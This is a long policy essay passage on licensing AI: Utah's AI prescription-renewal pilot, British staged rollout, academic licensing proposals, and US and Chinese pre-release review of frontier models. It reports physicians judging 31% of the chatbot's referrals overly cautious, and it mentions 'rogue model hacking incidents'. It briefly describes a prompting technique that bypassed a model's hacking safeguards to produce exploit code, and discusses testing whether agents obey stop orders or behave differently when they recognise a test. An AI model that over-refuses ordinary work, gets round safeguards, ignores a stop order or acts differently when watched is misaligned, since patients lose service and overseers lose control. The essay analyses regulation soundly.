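American states license doctors and generally let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited time to test a new product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the telehealth company Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The waiver lasts 12 months from signature, and the company may request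 one extension of up to 12 months.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor, whom she or her pharmacist can also request. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

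The agreement reduces human checks in steps. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company would sample only 10% of cases in the middle phase. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state could allow the smaller sample, but that would remove most of the evidence the phase was meant to produce.

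After seven months the service was still in its first phase. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

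Out of 100 requests, the first physician would question six or seven renewals, and about two would still lack a physician's approval after the second review. About nine patients would see a doctor unnecessarily. These figures are encouraging for a first trial, but the sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent stomach ulcer, the AI and both physicians could all approve renewing a blood thinner.

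The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. Access to the record would help with forgotten diagnoses more than having another physician read the same chat. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists improved requirements for health records and an independent evaluation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

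### When is the software good enough?

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it moves to the next phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. The state therefore has wide discretion over when to remove the advance check. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state promised only that the system must first show "consistent safety".

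Utah was more specific in a later agreement with another company, Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to achieve a physician agreement rate above 98% in the first 250 cases and above 99% in the next 1,000. If the state applied the 98% threshold to Doctronic's results in the same way, Doctronic would fail it, even using the more generous figure of 97%.

A company could reach a very high pass mark more easily with reviewers who approve whatever the system recommends than with careful ones. According to the state's slides, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only about nine cases in ten, a system cannot reach 98% agreement with one of them just by being right. Planted errors, like those an agency could use to test its benefits officers, would show whether the reviewers were checking.

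The sampling in the last phase would also find rare errors slowly. Suppose the system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and 20 of them are dangerous. If physicians check a random 5%, they will read 100 files and find one dangerous renewal on average, but in more than a third of months they will find none. Over three months, during which the system would issue about 60 dangerous renewals, the chance of finding none falls to about 5%, provided that physicians recognise a dangerous renewal when they read one.

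The agreement also doesn't require the software to return to the first phase after an update. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might spare patients unnecessary appointments, but the physicians would then have tested a more cautious version than the one in use. The FDA's change control plans deal with this problem by requiring a test for each planned update.

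### A medical board without a veto

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the service. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It pointed out that the state could change or cancel the trial at any time, and that other medical specialists had examined the plan before launch.

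Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, worries about patients whose condition has changed since the original prescription. Smith mentions blood thinners, which the system may renew even though they become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

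The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, records no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, since physicians were authorising every renewal. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

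It is also unclear who would pay for an injury. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello objects that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and the state has reported changes to the company's terms to clarify liability. But the state also promised not to discipline physicians merely for being named as the prescriber of a renewal the AI authorised.

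Utah could waive only its own law. The FDA regulates medical devices, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic considers its chatbot part of medical practice, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA stated in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's system, which may renew blood thinners, therefore opened to the public without the kind of federal trial, with fixed pass marks, that an eye test for referring patients to specialists went through.

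In October Utah added three more trials. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as initial acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's acne service also has three stages of physician review. A first prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The state has about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

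For the longer term, Utah is considering whether to license medical AI somewhat as it licenses physicians. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline it afterwards. A doctor's licence covers a wide range of work because years of training and examinations give some evidence of how she will handle unfamiliar cases. An AI system that passes the same examinations may still fail at tasks any doctor would find easy, so a licence limited to tested tasks would be safer.

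### Staged rollout in Britain

Britain may build similar stages into its general rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the government on 10 September. According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), the Commission recommended a staged rollout of new tools with continuous monitoring, and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA.

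The National Health Service already uses AI to detect strokes and skin cancers, as *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) notes. Under a staged approval, a few hospitals might use a new skin cancer program provisionally while the regulator compared its results with later biopsies. The comparison would show how the program worked with those hospitals' cameras and patients, which a trial elsewhere might not. Patients in those hospitals would bear more of the risk, so a doctor would still need to check each result during the first stage.

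These are recommendations, and the government planned to publish its response separately. Enforcement powers matter because monitoring does little good if the regulator cannot act on what it finds. In Utah the state can end the agreement for any reason, but a general approval usually protects its holder legally against sudden withdrawal.

### Four proposals for licensing algorithms

Scholars proposed licensing algorithms before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but would not ban uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, so the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm.

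Suppose a company expects its system to cause $10 million of harm a year. Without certification, it is strictly liable and will pay the full amount if every victim sues. With certification, it pays only when victims prove negligence. If they can do so in a fifth of cases, its liability falls to $2 million, so certification is worth up to $8 million a year. But the incentive to certify depends on victims making claims. HMRC compensated very few of the families whose Child Benefit it wrongly suspended. A company that faced so few claims would gain little from certification.

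In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt proposes a federal agency that would classify algorithms by how dangerous they are and how well people can predict and explain them. It would set standards for testing and disclosure. Only the most dangerous and opaque algorithms would need approval before sale, for which their makers would have to prove safety and efficacy. The agency could also stop companies from selling an approved algorithm for a different purpose. Tutt argues that algorithms resemble drugs because buyers cannot easily judge their quality and victims may not be able to trace a harm to its cause.

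Malgieri and Pasquale go further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would make high-risk systems unlawful by default until the developer showed that they were secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to their purpose and open to correction. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, most makers of such systems check their own compliance. Malgieri and Pasquale's test could exclude even a system that works as intended. For example, a program that accurately infers workers' moods might fail because an employer has no good reason to know them.

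The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the FDA's power over medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether the FDA's methods would suit the most advanced AI. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the company must carry out. The regulator's power to refuse approval influences a company long before the company applies, because it knows that a badly designed trial may not count. But they conclude that simply copying drug regulation would suit advanced AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can list all the possible harms, and several companies may contribute to one system.

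| Proposal | Position of a company without approval | What it must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer | May sell, but is strictly liable for harm | Safety |
| Tutt | May not sell the most dangerous and opaque systems | Safety and efficacy for a stated use |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | May not use any high-risk system | Accuracy, security, fairness and a legitimate purpose |
| Carpenter and Ezell's model | May not move to the next stage or to market | Good results in the experiments the regulator requires |

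Scherer's voluntary certificate suits injuries that courts can value in money. Malgieri and Pasquale's model protects people who would never sue, but it requires the regulator to judge fairness and legitimacy, which are the hardest questions because they have no agreed measure.

### How far algorithms resemble drugs

A drug has a fixed composition, so the tablets sold contain the same substance as those tested in the trial. A drug also has a defined use, and trials measure its effects by agreed endpoints such as survival or blood pressure. IDx-DR comes close to this model. It screens for one disease using images from one type of camera, and specialists had long agreed on how to grade those images.

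Other medical software depends more on where it is used. Epic, which supplies hospital records systems, sold a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals used it without FDA authorisation. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It identified only 33% of those who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. An approval process might have required such a test earlier, but a good result at another hospital would not have guaranteed one in Michigan. For such programs, the licence should also require local testing.

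Software that makes administrative decisions often has a fairly clear endpoint for a trial to measure. A Child Benefit claimant either lives in Britain or does not, so a trial of HMRC's final process on 500 cases would have shown how often it was wrong. Australia's welfare department had such evidence about Robodebt before the scheme began, and an outside authority with power to refuse a licence could have stopped the scheme on that basis.

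Endpoints are harder to define for hiring software. A maker might measure whether the program selects people who later receive good appraisals, but managers may give biased appraisals, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory model was more accurate on the researchers' data. Even with trial results, a regulator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment.

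A general-purpose chatbot also lacks a defined use, and licensing the underlying model raises separate constitutional questions in the United States. Regulators can avoid part of the problem by licensing a particular service built on the model. Utah did this when it allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions for listed drugs but not to prescribe new ones. But a change in the underlying model can affect every service built on it at once, and each licence holder would then have to repeat its tests.

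In some respects algorithms are easier to test than drugs. An agency can run a new version on thousands of closed cases in an hour, without risk to anyone, and repeat the test after every update, whereas researchers cannot try ten versions of a drug on the same patient from the same starting condition. Closed cases are biased because they contain only the facts that officials recorded at the time, but testing on them would expose many crude faults before they harmed a claimant or patient.

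### Barriers, capture, delay and weak tests

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies. A small software firm would struggle to pay for a trial with 900 participants. The FDA's standard fee for the type of application that IDx-DR needed was about $162,000 in fiscal year 2025, though small businesses paid a quarter of that. If only two or three companies can afford approval, buyers may get fewer products at higher prices, and one company's error will affect more people.

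Tiers reduce this burden by requiring trials only for high-risk systems. Tutt's proposal and Canada's directive on government software both work this way. But companies try to qualify for a lower tier. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises health professionals if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A company can therefore avoid licensing by keeping a person in the process, so regulators should test these reviewers before allowing lighter regulation.

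Licensing also gives companies a reason to win over the regulator. The FDA depends on industry for data, and fees from drug companies pay for well over half of its drug programme. In Utah, the office that selects the trials also evaluates them. It denies any financial interest in the outcome, but cancelling a trial would mean admitting it had chosen badly. Giving the medical board a veto would introduce a different financial interest, because doctors earn money from the work the software would take over. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license medical AI, blames much of the opposition on such economic fears. An independent evaluator who publishes the data would be a better check than either body alone.

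Delaying approval can also harm patients, though they are harder to identify. Suppose a regulator takes an extra year to approve an eye-screening program that would have tested 100,000 people who otherwise get no examination. If 10% of them have the disease, a program with IDx-DR's sensitivity would have found about 8,700 cases. A regulator faces more criticism for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, so it may be too cautious. Change control plans and staged approval are the most convincing responses, because they let a product reach some patients while the regulator is still collecting evidence.

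Weak tests are a more serious problem than slow ones, because a licence based on a weak test can mislead the public. The FDA lists more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, and it cleared most of them as "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, which often requires no new trial on patients. IDx-DR's trial is therefore not typical of the evidence behind medical AI products. A licence can also weaken later remedies. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks most state-law claims over a device's safety. Scherer's proposal would likewise make it harder to sue over a certified system, so people harmed because of a certifier's error would also find it harder to get compensation.

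A regulator that is unsure of its test can approve a product on condition that the company collects more evidence. The FDA did this in 2011 with Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but by then the drug was on the market and the burden of proof had shifted to the FDA. The company contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not complete it until 2023.

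An expiry date makes the company justify keeping its permission. In the European Union, a conditional approval for a medicine lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Doctronic's waiver in Utah also ends unless the state extends it. Even so, a regulator will find it hard to let a permission lapse if many patients rely on the service, and Doctronic already reports heavy repeat use. Utah could make it more realistic to refuse an extension by requiring Doctronic to keep enough physicians available to take over its patients' prescription renewals.

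## Government review of general-purpose AI models in the United States and China

Utah's prescription trial licenses one use of a chatbot. In 2026 the US government also began to influence when companies could release the general-purpose models that such services run on. These are AI models that can be used for many tasks, such as large language models, and the most capable are called frontier models. No US statute requires a company to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. China has checked public chatbots before launch since 2023, through a procedure officially called a filing.

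### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, two months after the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only if a statute or a constitutional power authorizes it to.

The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and several other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

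The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

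The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export law, and it did so ten days later.

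### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend software could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national's access; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
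| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | Planned public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | The White House shows its review framework to selected companies |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release the framework |

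The Commerce Department uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses such letters for chips and chip-making equipment going to specific buyers in China. The letter of 12 June covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

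The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore became available again before the version with more safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

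Four days later the department withdrew the controls altogether. According to Steptoe, another law firm, Anthropic had promised to search for security flaws itself, to report misuse, and to coordinate later launches with officials. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the classifier.

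### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

The government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its new model but did not order it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced that the company would at first limit the model to a few trusted partners because of this request, and added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners.

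CAISI then tested the model further. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model publicly, but a White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is formally correct, since OpenAI could have refused the request. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

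The White House completed its framework around 1 August but did not publish it. On 4 August another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described it, citing people briefed on that day's meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. During the government's 30-day period, the company would have to restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

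On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the government's pre-release review framework, the participants' names and the legal authority, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The framework itself is seven pages long. The government identified a draft executive order from May as the document covering its legal authority, and considers that draft privileged.

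The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which partners the government had cleared for early access. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was ready. To justify the secrecy, the government mainly cites national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists.

### The case for acting quickly

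The government had good reason to worry about these models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same capabilities. Officials may not have known on 12 June how extensive the bypass was, and a month of consultation would have given criminals and foreign intelligence services time to use it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly criticises the review, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

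Anthropic disputes that this particular bypass was dangerous. In the company's own tests, every model tested could produce the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers.

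The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. Its monitoring might also notice 100 attempts. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, and the company thinks people will probably find broader ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

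### The American review as administrative law

The letter of 12 June cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is hard to apply to all foreigners, because ordinary users, such as a French teacher who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay, do not work for military intelligence services.

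It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology counts as an export only if doing so "releases" the technology. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but does not see the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

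The department's best reply is that some of a model's capability leaves the country through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code, the version of a program that computers run, as an export of this kind, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The department would have a stronger case for controlling the transfer of weights, which is probably a release of technology.

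A secret benchmark is easier to defend than secret review rules, because developers could train a model to do badly on published test questions, and attackers might learn from them. Universities keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could similarly publish which capabilities count, how long a review lasts and what a company can do if it disagrees. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could add the technical parameters that worry it to the public export control list.

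The government gave Anthropic almost no reasons for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order before it could fix anything. The government could have given Anthropic a classified explanation without telling the public.

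The White House also held no public consultation. It discussed the framework with companies it chose, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that it largely left out open-source developers. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The framework took two months to write and was not an emergency order, which can reasonably be issued before consultation.

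The most damaging charge is that the government treated Anthropic unequally. Only Anthropic received an order, although the company says rival models could do what had alarmed the government. The Defense Department had been in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic since February. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who once worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. There are possible innocent explanations, such as that nobody had sent officials a similar report about another model, but neither Anthropic nor a court can easily check them without published criteria.

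Anthropic's models became available again through negotiation, not an appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the consultation and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how federal agencies must act. A court can still consider whether the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, brought such a challenge on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Waymo, by contrast, could demand a hearing on its freeway ban within 21 days.

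Critics want different remedies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to any restriction on access to the best American models. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress think the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but under a statute with clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The voluntary review partly addresses the complaint about timing, since companies can now learn of objections before launch. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

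### What the American review leaves untested

The executive order selects models by their cyber capabilities, and the June letter restricted who could use them. Neither addresses whether people can direct a model and stop it. This is separate from cyber capability, since a model may stop or fail to stop when instructed whether it is good or bad at hacking.

A test of how well a model can break into a computer would not show whether it does so without permission. This limitation matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as changing files or making payments with little supervision. The Center for American Progress refers to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents".

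A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order on model releases contains no such requirement for models sold to other customers, and press accounts of the framework do not mention one.

Evaluators could test part of this during the 30 days. They might give an agent a long task on a closed network, order it to stop when it is halfway through, and record anything it does afterwards. If the agent ignored one order in 1,000, 300 trials would have a 74% chance of showing no failure, but 3,000 trials would have only a 5% chance. Automation makes the larger number practical. Passing these trials would not prove that the agent behaves the same way outside the test, especially if it can recognise a test, so operators would still need an external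 way to cut off its access.

Anthropic has promised to give government evaluators early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could therefore test a company's models and safeguards without new legislation if the company agreed. It could not compel a company to take part, or stop the release of a model that failed.

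### China's algorithm register

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two overlapping procedures. Under its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of the algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. The company must state the algorithm's type and field of use, and attach a self-assessment and a description for publication.

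If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, which the company must display. If they are incomplete, the CAC must refuse registration and explain why. Formally, this is registration rather than approval, because the service may already be running and the provisions give the CAC no general power to reject an algorithm it objects to.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment in addition to the algorithm filing for any service that is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, such as a general chatbot. A company that only does research, uses a model internally or sells it abroad does not need to register under these measures.

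In practice, a company applies to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and the national office makes the final decision. The company submits its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked-keyword list and test questions. Officials also try out the service. Either level can hold up the application, usually by asking for changes. The 2023 measures set no deadline for this decision and list no grounds for refusal.

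Technical guidance from February 2024, which later became a national standard, is much more precise about the company's own tests. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything political.

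The CAC counted 302 registered generative services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. The total had passed 700 by the end of 2025. Apps that only call a registered model can use a lighter provincial procedure, which 105 apps had completed by the end of 2024. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not rejected ones, so these figures do not show how strict the review is.

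### What China adds on human control

China's standard mainly measures what a chatbot says. A public agent that runs on a generative model would normally need the same registration, but a test of 1,000 answers shows little about whether the agent will stop a payment when its user tells it to.

Other Chinese official texts deal with control more directly. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but they do not set a test for any particular model. A voluntary, government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI and recommends that developers keep systems under human control.

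A draft on AI companions, open for comment until 25 January 2026, would impose more specific duties. A companion app would have to let users leave easily and stop promptly when asked. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A provider would need a new security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

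If one in 1,000 users threatened suicide each month, an app with 100,000 active users would have to hand about 100 conversations to human staff, which a small team could manage. A service with 50 million users would have to hand over 50,000, or more than 1,600 a day. The rule would do little at that scale unless regulators also checked staffing and response times. The draft concerns a person's power to interrupt a conversation, which is much easier to guarantee than control over an agent working on its own.

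### Two licences in effect

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary review under an executive order; export law on a disputed reading | Departmental rules requiring a filing and a security assessment |
| Products covered | Closed frontier models, according to Axios | Generative services for the mainland public |
| Main test | Cyber capability, on a secret benchmark | Content, under a published standard |
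| Who can say no | The Commerce Department, if export law applies; otherwise officials can only ask | The CAC and its provincial offices |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None in the 2023 measures |
| Public record | No official list of reviewed models | A list of registered services, but not of refusals |
| Challenge | Court claims about legal powers or the Constitution | Administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit under general statutes |

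In both countries, the official name for the review understates the government's power. In China, generally only statutes and regulations of the State Council, the national cabinet, can create administrative licences. Measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rank below these, and calling its procedure a filing avoids the restriction. But a company cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public until the CAC registers it, so in practice the company needs the CAC's permission.

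The American review works as a licence only when a company expects bad consequences if it refuses. OpenAI's limited launch is good evidence that it expected them, though it may also have cooperated because it shared some of the government's concerns or wanted a say in the framework. A smaller developer with no government contracts and an open model might feel much less pressure.

China's procedure is more predictable. A Chinese start-up can read the standard, test its chatbot and estimate whether it will pass, whereas an American start-up that the White House did not invite cannot read the seven pages that describe the US review. The Chinese government also changed its 2023 measures after public comment, for example by dropping a proposed duty to retrain a model within three months of finding prohibited content. The Chinese standard is not necessarily fair, however, because it protects the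 state from criticism as well as users from harm, and a company that contests a refusal depends on authorities and courts under the same political leadership.

### Could Congress create a licence?

An American statute could not copy China's test of content, because the First Amendment protects free speech and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. Federal appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be protected speech, but both accepted that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The case for protecting a model's weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because people do not use weights to communicate ideas to each other. However, the people who write and read a model's answers have speech interests of their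 own.

Proponents can answer by requiring licenses only for dangerous functions, such as writing working attacks on power grids, and leaving opinions alone. They can also copy the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), under which the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the law did not protect it. A statute might let a developer release a model after 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend the ban. This would also reduce the risk, feared by the Center for American Progress, that officials would secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of approval.

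Limits on delegating power to agencies are a smaller obstacle. Congress may leave details to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient test that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025. But the court also expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic or political importance. That rule is a serious problem for a licensing system based on old export laws, but much less of one for a new statute that names the models covered, the harms that justify refusing a license and the agency in charge.

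Rulemaking is often too slow for this technology. California took 20 months to turn its draft rules on driverless cars into final ones, while Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department began three days after a launch and ended within three weeks. Congress could write the basic procedure into the statute and let the agency update technical thresholds through interim rules, taking comments afterwards. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

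Thresholds could draw on a scale that Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are already drafting to rate the severity of a bypass. The scale scores how much capability the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same. But the government would be judging the companies by a scale they had written themselves, so an agency would need to test it on cases the companies had not chosen.

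A licence cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The reported American framework reflects this limit in its promise not to restrict open models after release, but it also exempts them from review beforehand, when a review could still be effective. Proponents of licensing would apply it to powerful open models before publication and regulate the large cloud services that run them afterwards. Neither measure would stop a foreign developer from publishing comparable weights.

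Supporters of a delay can reply that it is still useful. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a month of early access gives the hospital's suppliers a month to repair them before attackers get the same tool. The benefit depends on how many flaws the suppliers fix in that time, how soon an unlicensed model catches up, and which suppliers get access. In the United States, officials choose those suppliers from a list they will not publish.

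## The United Kingdom's choice between existing regulators and a single AI regulator

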